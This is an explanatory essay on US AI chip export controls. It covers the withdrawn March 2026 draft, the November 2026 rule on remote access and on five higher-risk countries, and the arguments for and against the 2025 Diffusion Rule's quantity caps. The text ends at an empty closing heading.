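In early March 2026, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that officials were drafting a general rule for AI chip exports. Like the Diffusion Rule, the draft had steps based on quantity, but it measured quantity in GB300s. As in the Gulf agreements, a foreign government might have to invest in return for access.

The two accounts broadly agreed on how the smallest and largest installations would be treated. Those with up to about 1,000 GB300s would have gone through a fairly simple review. At around 200,000, the buyer's government would have had to make security commitments or invest in American AI. A thousand GB300s amount to 60 million TPP, or about 3,800 H100-equivalents. That is more than double the yearly small-order allowance of 2025, though unlike the review, the allowance involved no decision by an official. Two hundred thousand GB300s amount to about 760,000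 H100-equivalents, far above any ceiling in the Diffusion Rule for a single company in one country.

The accounts differed about the rules in between. In Bloomberg's, a company that wanted more than 1,000 chips would have needed pre-authorisation before applying for its export licence, and might have had to disclose details of its business or accept site visits. Its government would have become involved only if one company held more than 200,000 chips in one country. Reuters described another step, which would have required assurances between governments for installations of up to 100,000 chips. A company planning a cluster of 50,000 chips could therefore have dealt with Washington on its own under the rules Bloomberg described, but would have had to wait for governments to agree on assurances under those Reuters described. Officials were still debating the draft, so the two outlets may have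 described different versions of it.

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in mid-March, and none of its thresholds became law. Officials kept working on a narrower rule, and Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" that the administration might show to industry in September. The rule that BIS released in November has neither the 1,000-chip nor the 200,000-chip threshold.

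### Twelve million TPP for Chinese customers

BIS released its interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule that somebody else had written. The rule refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law to skip the usual advance notice and public comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

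The rule mainly targets remote access. A Chinese company that could not import H100s could rent them in another country, and BIS had long treated this as outside its rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014.

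The new rule mostly leaves that position in place and regulates the chips instead. Anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from the arms-embargoed countries or Macau. This applies wherever the data centre and the customer are located, because the test is where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

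A significant amount means more than 12 million TPP. It takes 758 H100s, at the chip's official score, or about 200 of the processors in a GB300 system to exceed that. The threshold is less than half the 2025 small-order allowance, but the allowance covered a year's purchases, while the threshold covers the computing power a data centre makes available. A customer with steady access to 700 H100s therefore stays below it however long the contract lasts.

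BIS said it wanted to cover computing power on a scale that can train or run advanced models. For training the most capable ones, 12 million TPP is a low threshold. At their theoretical top speed for 8-bit numbers, 758 H100s would take just over two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and by then the resulting model would be well behind the frontier. The same chips could fine-tune an existing model in far less time, or run one for many users. The threshold therefore covers much ordinary commercial AI as well as anything a military might want.

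Data centre operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among connected buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the 12 million TPP limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator has three sites that each give one Chinese customer 400 H100s, each site supplies 6.3 million TPP, which is well below the limit. But if the sites are linked, the total is 19 million and the chips need a licence. Most large cloud services work roughly as the definition describes, so the single-site figure may matter mainly to small operators.

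It is harder to tell how to add up the computing power supplied to several customers. BIS refers in one passage of its explanation to computing power supplied to "companies" from the listed countries, and in another to power supplied to "an entity". Ten unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each would together use 15.8 million TPP, though each alone would be far below the threshold. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of aggregation as key subjects for comments. It also suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest.

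The licence requirement has one large exemption, for commercial recommender systems such as those that online shops and social media companies use. BIS reasoned that these do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese shopping platform could therefore rent 5,000 H100s without a licence to recommend products, but would need one to train a chatbot. An operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer runs on the chips, which it can't learn from a purchase record or a TPP total.

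### Existing contracts and changes of use

The rule also covers chips that reached a data centre before it existed. Suppose a data centre in Japan bought 5,000 H100s for Japanese customers and later rents 2,000 of them to a company from Beijing. The chips stay in Japan, but US export law counts a change in an item's use or user within a country as a transfer. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the data centre's owner, its operator or somebody else, must get a licence. This applies even if the chips are in foreign-built servers, because the usual exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of American parts doesn't cover servers that contain these chips.

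Data centres already supplying more than 12 million TPP to such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". That penalty would hurt operators that still need American chips much more than those that have finished buying. A separate 30-day provision covers some shipments already on their way.

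According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also made "significant but contestable" assertions about whether earlier data centre arrangements of this kind were legal. In Wiley's reading, US export controls had not barred data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips could not be sent without a licence. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions therefore have a reason to comment on the rule even if they plan to drop their Chinese customers.

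BIS will review applications case by case, which makes renting chips easier to license than owning them. A Chinese company that wants to buy 100 H100s for its own subsidiary in Japan faces a presumption of denial. If it rents 700 from a Japanese operator, the new control does not apply, and if it rents 5,000, the operator needs a licence but faces no presumption of denial. BIS described the control as a "logical extension" of the restrictions on physical chips, although it is considerably looser. The difference may be deliberate, since a government can order an operator to cut off a customer but cannot easily recover chips after they are sold.

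### Five countries without an allowance

Under the second part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send any quantity of AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". All five were in the middle group in 2025, so their buyers would have had the small-order allowance. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

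Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that their suppliers meet the reporting requirements, which are monthly according to Stan. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia, where a local competitor has to apply for a licence first. The Diffusion Rule also favoured American companies, but unlike this exemption, it limited how much of their computing power they could place in one country. The exemption does not override the remote-access control, so an American operator in Malaysia still needs a licence to supply large Chinese customers.

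The examples below assume that no company has a Chinese parent unless the table identifies it as Chinese.

| Transaction | Result under the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| A Polish company buys 5,000 H100s for its own research | It needs no licence |
| A Thai company buys eight H100s for its own research | The seller needs a licence |
| An American company sends 8,000 H100s to its Malaysian data centre, which has no Chinese customers | It needs no licence, but must meet the reporting requirements |
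| A Japanese data centre rents 700 H100s to a Chinese AI company | It is below 12 million TPP and needs no licence |
| The same data centre rents the company 5,000 H100s to train a language model | It needs a licence, which BIS reviews case by case |
| The same data centre rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations | The exemption for recommender systems applies |

BIS also warned that governments tolerating evasion could face consequences including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. It could also cut off individual companies. Two days after the rule's release, Malaysia's government said the country's data centres must comply (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

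A third part concerns chips that factories make to other companies' designs. Since early 2025, chip fabricators and packagers have had to presume that certain advanced processors are data-centre AI chips unless someone shows otherwise. The new rule gives designers in countries that need a licence fewer ways to show that their chips are not. Without this change, a company that could not buy Nvidia's chips might have designed its own and ordered them from a foundry in a third country.

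### What remains of the 2025 rule

The November rule formally rescinded the worldwide licence requirement, along with the country caps, the ceilings for validated companies and the control on unpublished model weights. Licence requirements again depend mainly on the destination and the location of the buyer's headquarters, so the Polish company in the table can buy 5,000 chips without a licence. The Diffusion Rule would have counted those chips against a national cap.

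Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* lists the three licence exceptions for chips that the Diffusion Rule introduced. Artificial Intelligence Authorization covered buyers in the 18 partner countries, Advanced Compute Manufacturing covered chips held by manufacturers, and Low Processing Performance was the small-order allowance. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept the manufacturing exception while removing "a number of license exceptions". The partner exception and the small-order allowance were almost certainly among those removed, since both belonged to the framework that BIS rescinded. The loss makes little difference to partner countries, because their own companies no longer need a licence. A small buyer in Thailand or Brazil is worse off, because it now needs a licence and has no small-order allowance.

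Two exceptions for weaker chips, Notified Advanced Computing and Advanced Computing Authorized, predate the Diffusion Rule, so its rescission did not in itself abolish them. Nor did it abolish the original validated end user programme for data centres, which dates from 2024. None of these gives an ordinary buyer a yearly allowance of H100s without a licence.

### Bills before Congress

The bill most relevant to the November rule is the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, and the Senate has a companion version. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), it would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet or through cloud services. The bill sets no quantity, so BIS could keep the 12 million TPP threshold, choose another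 or require a licence for any amount.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill in June, argued that without it BIS had no authority to require a licence when foreign adversaries train models on American chips remotely. Five months later BIS partly addressed the problem by licensing the chips according to how a data centre would use them. That method requires an export, a re-export or a transfer abroad, so it does not easily reach a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The bill could cover such rentals. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, advises cloud companies to prepare for closer checks on foreign customers and to keep records of individual transactions.

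Two other bills from the same Congress define the chips they cover by type and performance, regardless of how many a buyer has already acquired. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The AI OVERWATCH Act, from December 2025, would let Congress review and block licences for sales to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales.

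## The case for limiting how much a buyer or country can acquire

The Diffusion Rule had defenders in both American parties. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), published the day the Biden administration released the rule, notes that the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had urged officials to go ahead with it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised the rule's approach in the *Wall Street Journal*.

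At a symposium in April 2025, Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, argued that if computing power is fundamental to AI, and the United States and its allies have a large lead in designing, making and using it, "then we should be careful where we send this" (Combs 2025, *'Nvidia has done just fine'*). That supports export controls of some kind, but it doesn't explain why a government should count chips. Supporters gave several further arguments for counting them, and a reader can accept some of these without the others.

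### Danger grows with the size of the cluster

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the most capable AI models to help people build chemical or biological weapons, mount cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. Training such models takes thousands of advanced chips working together, so a hospital with 200 chips adds very little to the danger. BIS set the small-order allowance for that reason, and intended the country cap to allow any model short of the frontier. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also gave BIS a legal reason to spare small buyers, because it calls for controls tailored to technologies that could pose a serious threat.

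CSIS estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was trained on roughly 25,000 A100s, which have about the same total TPP as 7,900 H100s. That was about five times one buyer's yearly allowance and less than a sixth of a country's cap.

A small cluster can do a large amount of work if it runs for long enough. At their theoretical top speed for 8-bit numbers, 1,699 H100s would take just over 11 months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which BIS expected models to become markedly more dangerous. Real training would take longer, but a buyer could also double its stock with the next year's allowance. The case for exempting small orders therefore depends on how capable other models are by the time the small buyer finishes training. If governments and companies have already had a year or two to prepare for models that capable, one more matters less.

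The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, supported the framework partly to reduce those risks. MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* also raised two complications in setting thresholds. Better training methods let developers get more from the same chips, and AI companies use computing power for much besides a model's initial training. Both make the size of a cluster a less reliable guide to the danger it poses.

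### A ceiling limits what can go astray

BIS can't monitor every server room. CSIS, which was mostly critical of the rule, read the caps as an admission of this. Caps could reduce the number of surplus chips, and so the number that might reach China, even if officials didn't find out who was passing them on.

A cap limits smuggling losses even if enforcement is very poor. If every chip sold to one middle-group country under ordinary licences ended up in China, the standard cap would hold the loss to about 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years. Without a cap, only the smugglers' budget and Nvidia's production would limit the loss.

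The guarantee didn't extend to small orders, which didn't count towards the cap. Ten front companies in one country, each using its full allowance from 2025 to 2027, could together have acquired about 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the cap. In its paper on compliance with the rule, CSIS listed small orders and the country quotas as the remaining loopholes, but expected far fewer chips to pass through them than before.

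Supporters also worried about the period before a ceiling took effect. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic asked the Trump administration to keep the rule in place while it considered changes, because any pause would give Chinese companies time to stockpile. Anthropic cited the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip that Chinese companies had been free to buy. They ordered about 1.3 million, worth $16 billion, before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. Because those were direct, legal sales to China, they are better evidence of how quickly buyers respond to an expected ban than of how many chips would have leaked through Poland or Malaysia.

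### Notices and licences show where the chips are

Before the rule, an exporter could sell thousands of H100s to a company in Warsaw without telling BIS. The agency knew of reports that Chinese firms had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where sales needed no licence. Sellers were supposed to notice who the buyer's ultimate parent was, but a parent could hide behind a shell company. BIS argued that a worldwide licence requirement would give the government "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of advanced chips.

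Someone persuaded only by this argument could support a notification threshold and oppose caps, since a notice gives officials much the same information whether or not the sale needs their approval. The argument also depends on officials reading the notices. *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), a comment from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, endorsed the rule's main security aims but urged officials to match any revision to their capacity to enforce it. Anthropic asked for more money and better monitoring tools for BIS.

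Paper records also show only where a seller delivered a chip, which may not be where it is now. In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, therefore recommended technology for verifying a chip's location. IAPS thought this could make enforcement stronger and less burdensome, and wanted it alongside a "strong, streamlined successor" to the rule.

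### Limits give buyers a reason to accept security standards

A company that can buy any number of chips has little reason to let American officials inspect its customer list. The rule would have given it a reason by exempting validated end users from the country cap, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as an incentive for foreign firms to adopt American standards. The exemption was more valuable to companies that wanted more computing power.

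Supporters of limits had an example in G42, an Emirati company. After the United States began requiring licences for chip exports to the Emirates in 2023, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft in exchange for access to Nvidia chips. The Biden administration and Microsoft both considered the deal an important success. It shows that at least one ambitious buyer would make considerable concessions for access, though a company with fewer resources might have settled for a smaller data centre.

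The bargain works only if buyers can't get the chips elsewhere. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Biden officials had spent much of the previous year considering whether China could fill the orders that American companies lost, and saw no evidence that it could soon export large numbers of AI chips. Huawei didn't appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced chips, and Chinese companies were still stockpiling and smuggling Western ones for use at home.

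That advantage would shrink as Chinese production grew, which was a reason to use it early. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an outside analysis, inferred that one aim of the rule was to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure and standards before China had enough chips to offer an alternative. A supporter might describe the same aim as establishing good security habits while buyers still had a reason to adopt them.

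### Keeping the largest clusters in the United States and partner countries

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security press release that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. This was partly a matter of physical control. If AI leads to major military and economic breakthroughs, the US government would rather have the machines that produce them at home, or in a country whose government it trusts, than in one that might later side with China.

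Anthropic put more weight on economics. Foreign governments were offering large investments and plentiful energy to attract data centres, and Anthropic feared that AI infrastructure would follow semiconductor manufacturing, where the American share of world production fell from 40% in 1990 to 12%. It warned that the United States might depend on data centres abroad within three to five years. Chips and electrical equipment were scarce, so a cluster in the Gulf could come at the expense of one in Texas. The scarcity also gave Anthropic a commercial interest in limiting foreign buyers, because limits could have left more chips for companies like itself that develop frontier models and need a great deal of computing power.

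A cap on foreign purchases doesn't increase the American power supply, however. Carnegie Endowment considered much of the rule's reasoning sound, but thought the rule made sense only alongside reforms to American energy policy and construction permits. CSIS cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that placed more than half of the world's AI data centre capacity in the United States, and more than three-quarters in the United States and the 18 partner countries combined. The limits would therefore mostly have preserved the existing distribution.

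BIS argued that people elsewhere could still get the benefits of AI because the rule placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. A company in Nairobi could use the best American models even if Kenya had no large cluster of its own. But chips can also be used remotely, and CNAS warned that keeping them in American or allied data centres wouldn't stop an adversary from renting them to train a frontier model. CNAS wanted BIS to keep the controls on model weights or, failing that, to make cloud companies check the identity of customers using frontier-scale computing power.

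### Why validated companies would have been 12 months behind

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted companies it had validated as trustworthy from the country cap, but set a separate ceiling for each. According to BIS, officials estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would require and how fast that size would grow over three years. They then set each company's ceiling at roughly the cluster size required for the most advanced models 12 months earlier, a gap BIS treated as one generation of models.

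The rule doesn't give the estimates, but its schedule of ceilings allows a rough reconstruction. A validated company could have had 270,000 H100-equivalents in one country in the last quarter of 2026. If that ceiling was a year behind the frontier, BIS expected the most advanced models to need about 270,000 in the last quarter of 2025, when the ceiling was 100,000. The same calculation for the first quarter of 2025 gives 120,000 at the frontier and 40,000 for the validated company. A one-year lag thus meant having a little over a third of the computing power that leading developers would need.

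BIS wanted the delay so that governments and developers could study each generation of models and develop safeguards before the largest clusters spread around the world. A longer delay would have given them more time, but made validated status less attractive and American chips harder to sell. BIS published three years of ceilings so that companies could plan, and intended to review later ones annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

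A senior official quoted in Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) thought American models were 6 to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, a validated company would have been training models about as good as those China already had, so stealing one would have gained China less than stealing a frontier model. The comparison is loose, because the official was talking about models and BIS about clusters.

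The ceilings applied separately in each country, so a company approved in three countries could have had 960,000 H100-equivalents by 2027. If it could train one model across all three sites, it would no longer have been a generation behind. To prevent that, BIS would have had to rely on the separate permission required for training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The lag also depended on BIS correctly forecasting how fast frontier clusters would grow.

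### Why supporters preferred steps to a ban or individual decisions

BIS had two objections to banning sales to the middle group, though a ban would have been simpler to enforce. Foreign companies and researchers might find valuable uses for AI that American firms would miss, and some would need large numbers of chips to do so. American developers might also need clusters abroad to keep their lead and serve foreign customers well.

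Judging every sale on its merits had already proved slow. The G42 agreement took months, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that officials thought negotiating with one country and one company at a time was far too cumbersome to repeat around the world. They wanted a standard approval that a company could earn once and keep using. With published thresholds, a company knows which procedure applies before it signs a contract, and officials can spend their time on buyers of 50,000 chips rather than buyers of 50.

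As the Trump administration prepared to repeal the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that the government might give away valuable technology for trade concessions that turned out to be worth little, or create such a logjam that it accidentally shut off exports. FDD (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, called the rule rigid but still asked for a replacement. Few of these supporters were attached to every detail of the rule, but they wanted some general rule because they thought that too much would otherwise be left to negotiation.

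### One cap for India and the Solomon Islands

The rule's cap makes no sense as an estimate of what a country needs, because it was the same for India, which has more than 1.4 billion people, and the Solomon Islands, which have fewer than a million. If each country had used its full cap, India would have had roughly one H100 for every 29,000 people and the Solomon Islands one for every 16.

The Bureau of Industry and Security called its country caps on AI chips "uniform default country allocations" and applied them to buyers without validated status. The caps were meant to limit diversion and encourage companies to seek that status. A large Indian operator that obtained it could have had more than six times India's cap by 2027.

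The cap can be read as a limit on how much computing power the United States would let unvetted buyers in any one country accumulate. Making that limit the same for every country makes some sense, because 50,000 diverted chips are equally useful to a Chinese military laboratory whether they come from India or the Solomon Islands. The Solomon Islands' large quota would have done no harm unless somebody applied to use it, and an application to send 40,000 chips there would have given officials an obvious reason to look closely.

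The reply works best for large operators. A medium-sized Indian company wanting 5,000 chips might not have been able to afford the guards, audits and paperwork that validated status required. Without that status, it would have had to share the national cap with every other such company. India has many of these companies and the Solomon Islands have few or none, so the size of the country still mattered for these buyers.

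### What supporters would have changed

CNAS wanted to keep "cap-like restrictions" on countries capable of overtaking the United States in AI, and named the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. This reason for a cap differs from BIS's concern about unvetted buyers. If the danger is that a rich state will build more than America does, a cap on the Solomon Islands serves no purpose, and even a validated company in Abu Dhabi may be a problem, however good its security is. CNAS also wanted chips to keep flowing easily in small quantities, so that people around the world would build their applications on American technology.

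In a comment in April 2025, Anthropic called for a smaller small-order allowance, noting that a buyer could use all of it, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic accepted that the allowance served legitimate commercial purposes but thought it also created a smuggling risk. It proposed no new figure, and suggested that the four departments that review validated end users should choose one after weighing smuggling against the needs of trade. It described several smuggling cases but did not estimate how many chips smugglers were likely to get through orders this small. Without that estimate, it is hard to say whether a limit of 1,000 or 500 chips would have stopped much smuggling or mainly increased the number of ordinary buyers who had to apply for licences.

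Anthropic proposed letting countries with good security move to a less restricted tier, which was more generous than the rule's offer to double the cap for middle-group governments that gave assurances. One way to qualify would be to sign an agreement with the United States on measures against smuggling. Anthropic wanted to require such an agreement from countries with a high risk of smuggling before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The government would have to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

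## The case against quantity limits

Chip makers and cloud companies opposed the Diffusion Rule before BIS published it. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle all lobbied against it, according to Fortune (2025). Governments in the middle group objected once they saw who was on the partner list, and the Trump administration took up both sets of complaints. When reporters suggested in March 2026 that the rule was coming back, the Commerce Department said it would not and called the rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" (quoted in 3DTested).

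Few of these critics wanted China to have the chips. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, wrote the most detailed attacks on the rule. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), he accepts that the United States must control the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and the training of frontier models that might match human abilities. He objected that counting chips is a bad way to find either.

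### What a chip count misses

Glueck argued that most AI chips in commercial data centres do ordinary work, such as helping banks catch money launderers, running features in office software and recommending products to shoppers. A threshold applies equally to a bank's 5,000 chips and a weapons laboratory's 5,000. Glueck added that these commercial chips are "on rails", meaning that the cloud company installs them for a particular service, owns them and watches them closely because they earn money.

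That argument is convincing for chips in a data centre that Oracle runs itself. But the country cap and the small-order allowance mostly dealt with chips sold outright to foreign buyers, whom no American company monitors. A chip's use can also change more easily than its location. An H100 that checks card payments in March can train a language model in April without leaving its rack, so the buyer's intentions at the time of sale aren't strong evidence of how the chip will be used.

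Glueck had a better point about the share limits for large cloud companies. Those limits counted AI chips regardless of their use, so a company that added thousands in Texas to run video games could have sent more to Brazil. Glueck's *America Last?* (2025) objects that the danger of a given number of chips in Brazil doesn't depend on how many the company keeps in Texas. That is hard to answer if the aim was to limit danger abroad. The ratio makes more sense as a way to keep most computing power in the United States and partner countries, which BIS also wanted.

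Glueck also thought that data centres able to train frontier models, with hundreds of thousands of chips, use too much electricity to hide. He wanted the government to find out who controls those sites and who their customers are, and to regulate only those sites. This is also a size threshold, but more than a hundred times higher than the 1,700 H100s at which BIS wanted licence applications to begin, so Oracle and BIS disagreed mainly about where to set the threshold.

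This also explains why Glueck called the small-order allowance "almost meaningless". A cloud company can't build much of a business on 1,700 chips, though a hospital would seldom need that many. Glueck was writing ten days before publication and expected small orders to count towards the country caps, but the published rule exempted them.

### Allies on the wrong list

An earlier draft listed twenty partners. Glueck pointed out that the final rule, two weeks later, left out Switzerland and Poland, and that nobody explained why. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to bitterly resent their treatment, because they had strongly supported American security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine.

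The partner list also created a legal problem for the European Union, because it included only ten of the 27 member states. EU law lets goods move freely between members, but the Diffusion Rule covered movements of chips between foreign countries. A company moving servers from Munich to Warsaw would have had to find a licence exception or apply to Washington for a licence. The rule would also have given a start-up choosing between the two cities a reason to pick Munich. On the day the White House announced the rule, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič of the European Commission said in a joint statement that they were concerned about the restrictions on some member states, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

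Supporters could reply that the limits had little effect on most countries, because most AI data centres were already in the United States and partner countries. CSIS thought this overlooked the political damage, since telling a country that it may not try to lead in AI is more offensive than telling it that it will probably never succeed. It expected some middle-group countries to respond by building modest AI industries, good enough to end their dependence on Washington, without siding with China.

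Malaysia had the most to lose from quantity limits, and so the best economic case against them. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis figures, reported that the country's data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. But a good deal of that growth came from Chinese customers, so supporters of the limits had good reason to worry about who would use the chips. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, was expected to lease 628 megawatts by 2027.

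A friendly government doesn't guarantee honest buyers. CSIS noted that officials had flagged some close partners in Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia as likely places for diversion. But a national cap restricts every company in a country because some might divert chips, and the companies can't do much about it. The Trump administration still treats friendly countries unequally, though it has changed which ones get the worse terms. Since November 2026, a Polish company can again buy freely, while one in Singapore needs a licence for a single chip.

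### Lost sales, and paperwork for harmless trade

Designing a new generation of chips costs a great deal before any are sold, so chip makers argue that every lost customer leaves less money for research. Fortune noted that Nvidia earned more abroad than at home and got 17% of its revenue from China. John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, warned that the rule would damage American competitiveness by "ceding strategic markets to our competitors", Data Center Dynamics reported.

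The 17% figure for China has little to do with country caps, because China already faced a presumption of denial. Glueck's claim that the rule shrank the world market for American chip companies by 80% is also hard to believe. The middle group had less than a quarter of the world's AI data centre capacity. Capacity isn't the same as sales, but limits on that group could hardly remove 80% of the market. The 80% is closer to the group's share of countries, since Glueck counted about 143 members, or roughly 77% of the world's countries.

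Scarcity weakens the revenue argument further. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell a chip barred from Warsaw to a buyer in Ohio at much the same price. It loses revenue if supply catches up with demand, or if the Warsaw customer gets used to another supplier while waiting.

The industry's objections about compliance costs were stronger. Nvidia complained that the rule covered technology found in ordinary gaming computers. That was true of the licence requirement, although a licence exception let sellers ship such cards almost anywhere. Glueck gave a stronger example. To gain validated status, a company would have had to meet the government's FedRAMP High security standard in data centres that held no government data. One of that standard's controls requires the data centre to be on territory under US jurisdiction, so no foreign site could meet it as written. BIS can't have intended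 to exclude every foreign site, but companies would have had to wait for it to clarify the requirement.

One of Glueck's calculations is wrong. The rule let a cloud company with universal approval put up to 25% of its computing power in the middle group of countries, with no more than 7% in any one country. Glueck divided 25 by 7 and concluded that the rule shrank 143 countries to three and a half. But the company could also have put 1% in each of 25 countries.

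Consultation might have exposed many of these faults. The Semiconductor Industry Association said BIS had rushed out the rule without meaningful input from industry. Glueck saw no AI crisis that couldn't wait 90 days, and wanted BIS to withdraw the rule and start again with an ordinary proposal open to comment.

### Would buyers turn to Chinese chips?

The critics' most serious warning was that limits on American chips would give the market to China. Glueck (2024), in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, wrote that the framework "guarantees" the United States will cede most of the world's advanced AI to China. Breaking Defense (2025) compared chips to drones, which China arguably came to sell all over the world after the United States restricted its own exports.

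The same could happen with AI chips only if China had chips to spare. In February 2025 CSIS concluded that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, because it was one or two generations behind in performance and manufacturing capacity. Glueck answered that a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. This works up to a point, but it takes more electricity and networking equipment, and it makes a shortage of chips worse.

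Available estimates of Chinese AI chip output suggest a severe shortage. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. If all of them had been 910Cs, Huawei's best chip at the time, they would have amounted to roughly 160,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill the standard caps of three middle-group countries. Kessler had an interest in showing that export controls worked. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who also favours strict controls, forecast in December 2025 that Huawei's output would provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, down from 5% in 2025.

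Both of those are forecasts rather than counts of what Chinese factories made in 2026. The behaviour of Chinese buyers is more recent evidence. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that a server with Nvidia's B300 processors costs up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen. *No Red Flags*, written for SemiAnalysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Other Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips across Southeast Asia until BIS intervened. Chinese buyers may seek out Nvidia chips because Chinese ones are scarce or because they prefer Nvidia's hardware and software. In either case, China is unlikely to have large numbers of competitive chips left over for Poland or Brazil.

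Very few foreign orders are known to have moved to Chinese suppliers. In the best-known case, a Malaysian deputy minister announced in May 2025 that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, but the minister's office withdrew the remarks about a day later. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. The reversal doesn't clearly show that Huawei lacked supply, because BIS had warned a week earlier that using Ascend chips could break US export law. The government might have backed away even if Huawei had plenty to sell.

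The November 2026 rule gave data centres across Southeast Asia a new reason to consider Chinese chips, but the first reports describe them looking for new customers instead. Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing power, told Bloomberg that Asian operators were trying to find customers in the United States and Western Europe for their spare capacity. These operators already own Nvidia chips, however, and three weeks is too short a time to redesign a data centre. Operators that have yet to buy chips will be a better test of whether the rule pushes buyers towards Chinese suppliers.

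So the evidence up to late 2026 favours the reply that Chinese supply is still too small to replace American chips. The critics' case is stronger over a longer period. Glueck argued that unmet demand abroad would draw capital to Chinese chip makers and spare Beijing the cost of subsidising them. Extra foreign customers add little while those companies can't meet demand at home, but once they can, a cap on American chips would give them a ready market abroad.

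China could also gain influence through open models. The Diffusion Rule controlled unpublished model weights but exempted published ones, so CSIS thought it would push middle-group countries towards open models, where Chinese developers were strong. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in releasing open models. Nobody was enforcing the rule when this happened, so the rule can't be the main cause, and repealing it didn't prevent the outcome its critics feared.

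### What the critics would do instead

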